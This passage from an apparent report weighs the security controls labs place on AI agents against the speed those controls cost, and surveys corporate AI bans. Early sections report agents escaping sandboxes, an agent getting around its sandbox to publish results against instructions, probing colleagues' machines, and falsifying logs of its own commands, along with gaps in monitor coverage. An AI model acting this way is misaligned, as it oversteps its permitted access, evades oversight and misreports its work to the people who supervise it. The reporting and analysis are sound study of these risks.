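Charnock and colleagues take the OpenAI and Anthropic cases from the companies' own disclosures and the Meta case from a press report. In all three, the labs were testing the models' hacking ability, so the models were already trying to break into something. An agent that is fixing a training script has less reason to look for holes in its sandbox. But at Anthropic and Meta, the cause was an ordinary mistake. Someone had misconfigured the test environment, which had an internet connection it should not have had. This can happen even when a lab's written rules are strict.

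An earlier case at OpenAI, during ordinary AI research, came closer to the kind of leak that labs fear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it devised a better schedule for lowering the learning rate. Its instructions were to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit their work publicly on GitHub. The sandbox blocked the submission. After about an hour, the model found a way around the sandbox and published the result, where earlier models had given up.

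OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The harm was small because the result concerned a public contest and a tiny model. But an agent had published an algorithmic insight against instructions, and a rival lab's model was soon using it. No attacker was involved. The agent put the contest's rules, which were harmless text written by strangers, ahead of its user's request, and this is the weakness Willison describes.

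OpenAI paused internal access to this model after several such incidents. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines whole sessions instead of single actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then restored access for a limited group.

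To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model explored other machines running under its user's name, then tried to get into machines belonging to other employees. The limits on its identity stopped it, even though the monitor missed the attempt.

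OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in was much more disruptive. It stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly soon, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The company said that meeting the new standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

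Under the new rules, any job that runs code written by a model needs a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one job or its supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. It removed shared services that might have flaws and cut back "standing privileges", the access that accounts hold even when they don't need it. The strictest version applies to Astra and all work related to hacking.

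### How much monitoring covers

Sandboxes sometimes fail, so labs also monitor what their agents do. OpenAI's system starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their outputs, though the share varies a lot from job to job.

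Labs publish little about how much of their agents' work they monitor. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. But its monitors for models' written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest, such as internal deployments and frontier training runs. It now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

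In a three-week test in March 2026, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents covered only Claude Code, so agents running in other programs went unmonitored. A bug also hid the work of subagents, which handle parts of another agent's task. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Monitors can miss bad behavior in the work they cover. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch more than 80% of the bad behavior they are tested on. In a METR experiment, monitors caught an average of 52% of bad behavior when they saw only an agent's actions and 80% when they also saw its reasoning. If a lab monitored 99.9% of its agents' work and caught 80% of the bad behavior there, it would miss about 20% overall, almost all of it in monitored work. This assumes that bad behavior is spread evenly across the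 agents' work, which wasn't the case at OpenAI, where the worst incident took place in the part without those monitors.

Records of what agents did can also be unreliable. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. They estimated that about 10% of what the agents did was missing, and found that in about 7% of the transcripts the agents had falsified the record of their own commands. The review took six days on site and about $400,000 worth of AI use.

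### Saving time and widening the damage

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into the chance that something goes wrong and the damage if it does, which it calls the "blast radius". Better models reduce the chance, but labs have also been quickly granting agents wider permissions, which increase the potential damage. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result.

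A made-up example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 sessions, and each mistake wastes an hour of work. The average loss is 3.6 seconds per session. A better model makes a serious mistake in only one of every 10,000 sessions, so the lab gives it wider access, and each mistake now wastes 100 hours on average. The average loss rises to 36 seconds per session. If the wider access saves ten minutes per session, that easily outweighs the loss. But a lab that runs 10,000 sessions a day should expect about one such accident a day, and some will waste far more than 100 hours.

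Averages are also a poor guide to protecting secrets, because a lab can't take back a training recipe once a rival has read it. It can, however, restore deleted files from a backup and rerun a failed experiment. That suggests giving agents broad permissions where mistakes can be undone, such as editing and running code inside the project folder, and strictly limiting anything that leaves the lab. Claude Code's sandbox roughly follows this pattern, since the agent can write and run code in its folder but can't use the network by default.

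Strict isolation has drawbacks besides delay. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, its customers' security teams found that their software could no longer monitor activity inside it. They can retrieve a log afterward, but that doesn't replace live monitoring.

Research agents are also harder to restrict than most others. Delaney and colleagues expect that agents built to automate AI research will need extensive access to a lab's code, training systems and computing power. They want labs to report whether their models can run commands and with what privileges, how much model-written code goes into live systems without human review, and whether a model can raise its own level of access. A lab that gives an agent all this access can restrict very little beyond its outside connections and its budget.

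The budget is the easier of the two limits to relax. At $3 per chip-hour, the six runs that waited overnight for the engineer would have cost about $3,500, and wasting that money would not have revealed anything to a competitor.

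## How much speed do the restrictions cost?

When the overnight agent asked for a bigger budget, nobody answered for 12 hours. Waiting for approval is one of five ways in which a security rule can slow research:

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| No tool at all | Engineers on a secret project may not use AI |
| A weaker tool | Engineers use the in-house model when a rival's is better |
| Waiting for approval | An agent's request sits unanswered overnight |
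| Missing context | An assistant can't search the logs of the team that already fixed the fault |
| Repeated work | Two teams solve the same problem because neither can see the other's results |

### A formula for the cost

The formula below is a made-up illustration, not a result from any study. Suppose that:

- a lab restricts a share r of its work, measured by how long the work would take without AI
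- the best tool makes unrestricted work s times faster
- the permitted tool makes restricted work q times faster
- approvals add a fraction a of the original time

Then the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − r)/s + r/q + a)

Take 100 hours of work, of which the lab restricts 30 (r = 0.3), and add two hours of approvals (a = 0.02). If the best tool doubles an engineer's speed and restricted work gets no AI at all, the unrestricted work takes 35 hours, the restricted work takes 30 and the approvals take two. The total is 67 hours, a speed-up of about 1.5. Other values of s and q give these results:

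| Best tool (s) | Permitted tool (q) | Total hours | Speed-up | Speed lost compared with no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no AI) | 67 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 56 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 (no AI) | 39 | 2.6 | 74% |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 6.7 | 33% |

A fixed restriction takes away more of a lab's speed as AI improves. If a lab bans AI for 30% of its work, it loses about a quarter of its speed when AI doubles the pace of work, and about three quarters when AI makes work ten times faster. In a project that would take 100 hours without AI, the restricted work takes 30 hours in both cases, while the rest shrinks from 35 hours to seven. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only about 3.3 times faster than without AI. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law, because the part of a program that they can't speed up limits the speed of the whole.

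Approvals work the same way. With no other restrictions, two hours of approvals per 100 hours of work would cut a twofold speed-up to 1.9-fold and a tenfold speed-up to 8.3-fold.

A lab avoids most of this growth if its permitted tool improves as quickly as the best one. If q stays at 80% of s and there are no approvals, the lab loses about 7% of its speed, however good AI gets. So as AI improves, the slowdown grows much less under a rule that allows a slightly worse tool than under a rule that allows none.

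Missing context lowers q because an assistant that can't see the relevant files helps less. Repeated work adds to the original 100 hours. The formula also leaves out chips. Researchers often wait for training runs, which a better coding tool doesn't shorten, so the restrictions would probably slow a lab's progress less than they slow its engineers' work.

### Losing AI altogether

METR (2026) effectively tested a full ban on AI use. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second round that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers needed 18% less time with AI and new recruits needed 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. At that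 rate, banning AI from 30% of the work would reduce a lab's speed by only about 6%.

METR thinks these numbers are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. Lower pay in the second round also discouraged some people from taking part. But the reluctance to work without AI is itself evidence of a drawback, since engineers may avoid a secret project if the lab bans AI on it, or delay its dullest tasks.

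People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When the question was worded the same way for each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These estimates may be inflated, because in METR's first experiment, from February to June 2025, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

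Italy abruptly banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although developers closed notably fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). This is weak evidence of how a ban would affect AI labs today, because Italy's ban removed a chatbot, whereas a lab that barred AI now would lose agents that run experiments by themselves.

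### Using a weaker tool

Most labs that restrict outside tools leave their staff with another model, so the gap between the two models matters more than the gap between AI and no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides the best measurement of such a gap. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speed-up.

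Anthropic released the two models only about four months apart. If a lab's permitted tool were that far behind on all restricted work, and the best tool doubled an engineer's speed, the formula would give a speed-up of about 1.6 with the same r and a as before. But the evidence comes from a pilot with a single task. That task suited a strong model, because there is always room to make a script a little faster and a better idea directly improves the result.

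Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found that losing access to a higher-scoring model had almost no effect on everyday coding. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua compared 297 developers who had been using it with 8,908 who never had. Most of the 297 switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua counted how many pull requests (proposed code changes) the developers merged within a week.

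The share was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, and the difference could easily have been chance. They each opened about 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. When it returned, they named it on only 27% of their pull requests, which suggests many of them didn't miss it much.

Hua's measure could miss a real loss, though. These developers already merged nearly 93% of their pull requests within a week before Fable 5 existed, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample Hua examined more closely, authors merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge shows only that the author was satisfied. Hua also didn't measure how many hours the work took or how ambitious it was.

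The two results are consistent if a stronger model helps mainly on hard, open-ended work. Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the tasks developers give to agents. A lab's engineers do plenty of such tasks, and a weaker tool would slow them little there. But making training code faster is closer to METR's task, and labs most want to keep the details of that kind of work secret. Rules based on how sensitive the material is will therefore tend to restrict AI use where the better tool helps most.

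An older trial suggests smaller gaps. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use either no AI or one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%, so a permitted tool that was a year behind would slow people down only a little. Better models wrote better answers on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work. The gains from AI were much smaller on tasks that required several steps in other software. But the participants used a chat window for tasks that took about 26 minutes, so the trial probably underestimates the gap between two agents that work for hours.

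The only evidence about named labs is opinions and anecdotes. Google researchers reportedly thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Google's, at a time when most Google staff could not use Anthropic's. 404 Media reported that Google employees were sharing memes about how bad the company's AI was. A Google spokesperson responded that the company encourages its engineers to criticize internal tools.

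In January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote that Claude Code had generated in an hour what her team had built over the previous year, according to PPC Land. This doesn't mean the tool made the work thousands of times faster, because Dogan had spent a year learning what the system should do before she wrote the description she gave Claude Code. She also mentioned that not everyone at Google had agreed on the design, a disagreement that a better tool would not have settled.

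Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. A lab that approves one model and reviews the decision only once a year could therefore leave its staff with a tool well behind the best one, and might struggle to tell how far behind.

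### Approvals and supervision

Evidence on approvals is weaker because it describes how people behave but doesn't measure how long approvals take. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. An approval rule can therefore take up attention without adding much security.

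The survey gives no value for a, and measuring it would be difficult. An engineer who makes five requests a week and waits half an hour for each would wait 2.5 hours, or about 6% of a 40-hour week, but could do something else in the meantime. Some developers in METR's second experiment worked on other tasks while their agents ran, which made their reported times unreliable. The time lost per request is between the few seconds it takes to send it and the whole wait, depending on whether the engineer has other useful work.

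Some controls may save time. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the answers, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A sandbox that keeps a log provides much of this. Anthropic's sandbox also removed most of Claude Code's permission requests, so for some work a well-designed limit could slow staff less than a looser rule that relies on human approval.

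RAND's experts could describe the friction but not quantify it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect very little burden at insight levels 1 and 2, noticeable constraints at level 3, and changes at levels 4 and 5 that would reshape how a lab operates. The experts disagreed about the strictest measures, but neither side generally denied their high cost or the need for security.

### Secrets that colleagues can't use

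Delays from missing context and repeated work are the hardest to see, because a team rarely learns about the result that would have helped it. The best evidence on how secrecy affects later inventions comes from the Second World War. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all of the orders at once in November 1945.

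The secret inventions were more important than average, so simply comparing them with other patents would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long the secrecy lasted, which was years for an application from 1940 but months for one from early 1945. He compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference depended on the length of secrecy.

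Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years. Among firms without government research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940. Most of that gap was in patents filed three or four years afterward, and it then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on invention, because the ideas came back into use once they were public. The orders also kept the inventions secret, since technical terms from the secret patents became common in books and other patents only after 1945.

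Firms went on citing their own secret patents as usual, and the loss fell on outsiders who could have built on them. A lab that puts a project in a compartment puts its other employees in the position of those outsiders. Gross found no such loss for firms that held government research contracts, perhaps because they could ask permission to share a secret with trusted partners. If so, a lab could avoid much of the loss by letting someone brief the right people, as OpenAI reportedly began to do after its strictest period.

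The size of the effect doesn't apply to AI labs. Wartime secrecy lasted years and covered a whole economy, whereas an AI lab might keep a result from another team for months. AI methods also go out of date much faster than radar did, so a three-month delay could take up most of the time that an insight is useful. And Gross counted citations, which patent examiners mostly chose at the time. Citations show that someone invented something related, but not how much secrecy delayed it.

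### What a leak costs

A lab accepts these delays to avoid losing its lead. If computing needs halve about every eight months, as mentioned earlier, a rival that obtained all of a lab's methods from the past eight months could train an equally good model with half the chips, without paying for the research behind those methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A rival that stole finished methods would spend something closer to the cost of the final run.

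A rough calculation, again only an illustration, puts both costs in months. A restriction that takes away 10% of a lab's speed costs it about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a leak would wipe out a six-month lead, the restriction pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of such a leak by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 divided by 6). Applied to the four cases in the formula's table, this gives:

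| Speed lost | Progress lost per year | Fall in the yearly chance of a leak needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 percentage points |
| 25% | 3 months | 50 percentage points |
| 33% | 4 months | 67 percentage points |
| 74% | 8.9 months | Impossible, because the rule costs more than the lead is worth |

These numbers are hard for a rule about AI tools to meet, because secrets would still leak through conversations and departing employees. A narrower rule would slow the lab much less. If the lab restricted only 3% of its work, gave those engineers a tool half as fast as the best one and required no approvals, it would lose about 3% of its speed even when AI makes other work ten times faster. That loss would be worth accepting if the rule prevented a leak that otherwise had about a 6% chance of happening each year. Banning AI entirely on that 3% of work would raise the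 loss to 21%.

The calculation probably overstates how much restrictions slow a lab, because chips also limit its speed. It overstates the harm of most leaks too. One stolen recipe rarely erases a lab's whole lead, and if rivals would have found the trick within three weeks anyway, the lab loses at most three weeks. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone else, for example if a leaked method helps someone build a dangerous model. RAND did not try to estimate the damage from theft, so the six-month figure is a guess.

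### What labs could publish

A lab could measure most of these terms with records it already keeps. Useful figures would include:

- the share of engineering time that goes into projects where staff may not use the best available model
- how many approval requests staff and agents make, how long the median request waits, and how many requests reviewers refuse
- how long each group of staff waits for a new model after its first internal use
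- how often two teams discover that they have solved the same problem

The labs could also repeat METR's fixed task with both the permitted tool and the barred one, using made-up code so that nothing leaks. Or they could copy Hua's method whenever a rule changes for only some engineers, as happened when Google let more engineers use Claude and when Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licenses.

METR (2026) used Claude Code transcripts to estimate how much time the tool saved seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and got factors of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as soft upper bounds, because people choose to use AI on the tasks where it helps most. A lab could make the same kind of estimate for teams inside and outside a compartment, and comparing the two would be more informative than either estimate alone.

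Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about this. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarizes an 11-week study in which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

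## How do security rules limit AI use in ordinary firms?

Anthropic withheld that evidence because a rival lab could use it. Most companies that limit their staff's use of AI worry instead that an employee will paste something confidential into a tool the company doesn't control. Large firms began restricting AI tools for this reason in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Approved tools have since replaced the best-known restrictions from that year.

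### The bans of 2023

In spring 2023, Korean media reported that several Samsung employees had uploaded sensitive data to ChatGPT. According to Gordon's *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023), one pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared the contents of an entire meeting to have the chatbot write the minutes. On May 1, Samsung barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools for work and warned that violations could get them fired. It soon added that the ban was temporary.

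The concern was what OpenAI might do with the code, since the company said at the time that it could train its models on what people typed into ChatGPT. Nobody is known to have stolen or misused the code. A week before Samsung's memo, OpenAI had announced that it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training, but Samsung's engineers had apparently used the ordinary service.

JPMorgan restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 under its standard controls on other companies' software, not in response to an incident, according to a Telegraph report cited by Fortune (2023). The restriction is a weaker measure than it sounds, because a bank with such controls blocks every new program until someone has checked it.

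Most banks started with blanket bans for most of their staff, usually citing data privacy and copyright, according to *Banks must loosen up on ChatGPT use*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. Apple restricted ChatGPT for some workers in May 2023 and asked employees not to use GitHub Copilot, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal document and unnamed sources. Amazon had warned its staff that January not to upload confidential information.

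Vendors responded to these fears by developing products for businesses. *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Microsoft was working on a private version of OpenAI's software that would keep a company's data out of training, at up to ten times the ordinary price. OpenAI was preparing its own business version.

### What became of the bans

| Company | Rule in 2023 | What staff use now |
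|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Restricted ChatGPT | Its own assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, since 2024, but no outside agents |
| Apple | Restricted ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot for some staff | Reportedly, custom versions of Claude on Apple's own servers |
| Samsung Electronics | Barred outside chatbots | ChatGPT, Codex, Gemini and Claude, since June 2026, with differences between divisions |

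By July 2024, about 18 months after restricting OpenAI's chatbot, JPMorgan had given about 50,000 of its 240,000 employees access to an assistant called LLM Suite, one division at a time, according to Fortune (2024). The assistant also runs on OpenAI's technology, according to OODA Loop. JPMorgan had therefore kept the supplier but changed the program and the terms, much as Google later did when it let engineers use Claude inside its own development platform.

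Apple may have gone further. In a January 2026 interview reported by 9to5Mac, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman said that Apple "runs on Anthropic at this point" and has custom versions of Claude on its own servers. TechSpot notes that this would keep unreleased code off an outside provider's machines. The claim rests on Gurman's remark alone, although he is known for his sources inside Apple.

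Samsung's temporary ban lasted three years. Meanwhile, the company encouraged its staff to use Gauss, its own model. In April and May 2026 it tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees, according to Digital Today. Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026) reports that in June the company gave its consumer-products division access to all three and kept Gauss, which connects to Samsung's internal systems. Later that month, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and for everyone in the consumer-products division worldwide. OpenAI called it one of its largest business deployments.

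Reports on Samsung's chip division differ. Nam writes that the division had no final schedule for outside tools. *Business Community Ends 'AI Isolation'* (Song, 2026), published a day later, reports that it was already using Claude and planned to add ChatGPT that month and Gemini by the end of the year. OpenAI's announcement should cover the division's staff in Korea, but it doesn't show how much of the chip work the tools may read.

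Better contracts made these reversals possible. In its announcement, OpenAI stressed data protection, control over who has access, and the ability to work within Samsung's security policies. But OpenAI was selling the product, and Samsung gave a different reason, which was that it wanted staff to choose the tool that suited their work. Samsung's chairman had also called for faster adoption of outside AI. It is hard to say how much of the change came from Samsung's security worries being met and how much from its executives deciding that falling behind was worse.

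Bans also work badly when staff ignore them. Senior risk managers at banks told a Risk.net conference that blocking the tools was untenable because of "shadow use" (use the employer hasn't approved) and because restrictions put off new recruits. A bank that blocks a chatbot on its own network can't stop an employee from photographing the screen and asking the same chatbot on a phone. If the employee uses a personal account, the ban may increase the leakage it is meant to stop.

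### How common are restrictions?

A Cisco survey that OODA Loop cited in about August 2024 found that 27% of organizations had banned public generative AI tools at least temporarily. The figure may be somewhat high, because Cisco sells security products and benefits when companies worry about leaks. It is also more than two years old and may be out of date.

The figure's wording limits its usefulness more than its sponsor does. "At least temporarily" covers a firm that blocked ChatGPT for two weeks in 2023 as well as one that still blocks everything. Samsung would count, although it is now among OpenAI's largest business customers, and so would JPMorgan, although tens of thousands of its staff had an assistant by then. The figure shows that early bans were common, but it gives almost no information about how many engineers lack a good coding tool in 2026.

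A better survey would have separate questions on chatbots and agents, and on engineers and other staff, because many companies now allow one of each pair and restrict the other. It would also need anonymous answers from employees about unapproved use, since their employers can't see most of it.

News reports can't fill the gap because reporters write about famous companies that ban famous products. They don't cover a software firm with 80 employees that signed a business contract in 2024 and didn't revisit it. So the cases here probably make ordinary firms look stricter than they are.

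### Goldman Sachs takes agents away from traders

In October 2026 Goldman Sachs updated its internal guidance to limit Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools to engineers. Most traders and bankers, who had been using them for months, lost access. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) reports that "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software, kept it. Goldman has more than 12,000 developers among roughly 47,000 staff, so the rule excludes up to three-quarters of its employees, though far fewer had been using the tools.

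Traders had used the agents to monitor clients' trading, model market moves and positions, and put together text and charts. As recently as July, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised non-technical staff for "vibe coding", or describing a program and letting an AI write it. These staff passed their tools to the engineers to improve.

Nearly all the accounts derive from one Bloomberg story, which relied partly on unnamed people. 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026), from a Taiwanese outlet, reports that Goldman's spokesman, Nick Carcaterra, explained that the bank had weighed productivity and risk. State of AI quotes only a vaguer remark, that Goldman gives staff certain tools "to determine the best use cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, finds the official reasons thin and suspects that the real problem lies in rules and training.

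Fear of Anthropic is a poor explanation for Goldman's restrictions, since the bank still gives Claude Code to its software developers and uses Anthropic's models elsewhere. Anthropic engineers spent six months at the bank helping build agents for trade accounting and for taking on new clients. Goldman is also a lead underwriter of Anthropic's stock market listing.

The rule depends on who is using the agent, which suggests that Goldman worries about what happens to the code afterward. Suppose a trader asks an agent for a program that totals a client's open orders. The agent reads the spreadsheets on the trader's computer, writes a script and runs it. If the script counts cancelled orders as open, the trader sees the wrong total and may trade on it. When an engineer writes the same program, a colleague normally reviews it, and it goes through tests before anyone relies on it. The trader's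 program skips those steps and runs on a machine that holds client information.

Cost could also explain the rule, since a bank that doubts the productivity gain might not want to pay for agents outside engineering. The reports don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the traders lost an agent that writes and runs code by itself. Goldman's in-house assistant, which Fortune (2025) describes as a way to reach several companies' chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, is still available across the firm, but it doesn't replace such an agent. Cornelißen reports that the affected teams are working more slowly again.

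Goldman had restricted Claude once before, for a different reason. In April 2026 it removed the model from the internal platform that its Hong Kong bankers used, but kept ChatGPT and Gemini. The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says* reports that the bank had consulted Anthropic and then interpreted their contract strictly. JPMorgan did the same in June. According to a source cited in FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026), the obstacle was Anthropic's ban on using its models in Greater China, not the banks' own security needs.

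### Who sets the rules

JPMorgan is stricter than Goldman about agents. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned in October 2026 of "rogue agents" and said the bank allows no outside agents internally, according to 商傳媒. The same article says Bank of America restricts agents' access to customers' deposits, and Citigroup forbids third-party agents to log in to accounts or make trades. Those two rules seem to concern agents that act on customers' accounts, so we can't infer from them what the banks' engineers may use.

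Banks answer to regulators for client information and for the trades they make, no matter who or what wrote the code. Similarly, the US health-privacy law, HIPAA, requires a hospital to sign a specific agreement with any vendor that handles patient records for it, so a doctor can't simply paste a patient's notes into a personal chatbot.

Defense contractors have the least freedom, because they may process classified material only on systems that the government has authorized. The government can also designate a vendor a supply-chain risk. FStech reports that the Trump administration did this to Anthropic in early 2026 and that Anthropic sued the Pentagon. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to The Next Web.

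An ordinary software firm has fewer outsiders to satisfy. Privacy law applies to its customers' data, but no regulator inspects how it fixes a bug in its menus. Its limits on AI are often meant to control spending. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (June 2026) reported that Uber had capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each coding tool after using up its AI budget early in the year. An engineer who reaches the cap on one tool can switch to another. A company whose 5,000 engineers all reached the cap on a single tool every month would spend $90 million a year.

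### Why a standard contract is often enough

For a firm that sells booking software to hotels, the worst possible theft would be of guests' names and card details, followed by the passwords to its live database. Its source code matters less, because a thief who copied it would still need hotels as customers.

The firm can keep passwords and guest data away from an outside agent without making the agent much less useful. It stores the passwords outside the code and gives engineers a test database of invented guests. An agent can find out why bookings for February 29 fail just as well with an invented guest as with a real one. A few faults appear only in real data, and the firm can investigate those without the agent or with a tool it trusts more.

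The firm's remaining concern is its source code. The vendor's standard business terms on training and retention cover most of that concern, because the vendor has no hotel software of its own that the code could improve.

A lab can't make the same separation. Invented data wouldn't have helped the engineer whose training run kept crashing, because the method itself was secret.

| Organization | What it mainly protects | Who sets the limits | What usually settles the matter |
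|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Customer data, passwords, code | The firm, within privacy law | A business contract and test data |
| Bank | Client information, trades | The bank and its regulators | A contract, plus limits on who may run agents |
| Hospital | Patient records | Health-privacy law | A contract that meets the law's terms |
| Defense contractor | Classified and restricted material | The government | An authorized system |
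| Chipmaker | Designs and manufacturing methods | The firm, and concern for national core technologies | Outside tools for less sensitive work first |
| AI lab | Weights, training methods, results | The lab | Often an in-house model, because the vendor may be a rival |

Some ordinary firms have secrets that resemble a lab's. A bank's trading models, for example, are valuable know-how that fits in a few files. Goldman lets its strats, who work on models of that kind, use Claude Code. It would be unlikely to do so if it expected Anthropic to trade against it. This is good evidence that whether the vendor competes with the firm matters as much as how valuable the secret is, though Goldman may also limit which files its strats' agents can open.

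Chipmakers complicate that conclusion. SK Hynix, a Korean memory-chip maker, doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build models, yet it reportedly restricts general outside agents. Its staff use internal services built on open-source models. In June 2026 its chief executive, Kwak No-jeong, said the company was considering ChatGPT Enterprise and would bring in outside AI gradually, starting with work unrelated to "national core technologies". A semiconductor industry official told Song that chip companies must be very careful about anything that might send information to outside servers.

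SK Hynix therefore ends up close to RAND's level 4 rule, even though its vendor is not a rival. If a secret is valuable enough, the risk of a break-in at the vendor justifies keeping it in-house. Samsung moved faster, even though it supplies memory chips to OpenAI, which might want to know what they cost to make. The two companies have similar secrets but set different limits, and some of the differences between labs may also be a matter of judgment.

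The distinction between ordinary firms and labs could also shift. The Claude-based agents at Goldman do trade accounting, and other software companies sell banks products for that job. If Anthropic sold such agents widely, an accounting-software firm whose engineers used Claude Code would be showing its code to a competitor, and would have to decide whether a promise not to train on that code was still enough.

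## Do AI labs adopt AI more slowly than ordinary software firms?

AI labs seem to be ahead of ordinary software firms on most measures of AI adoption, but at least one company that trains frontier models was behind many of those firms in access to the best outside tools. An accounting-software firm that worries about Anthropic's plans can keep using Claude Code while it decides what to do, but in early 2026 most Google engineers couldn't use it.

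"Adoption" can mean how many staff use AI, how much of the work AI does, or how soon staff get a new model. Nobody seems to have published all three measures for both a lab and a comparable software firm, so the comparison rests on company statements, press reports and one government survey.

### How many staff use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Every AI lab would count as a user, so the labs are ahead of the computing and publishing firms that don't use AI.

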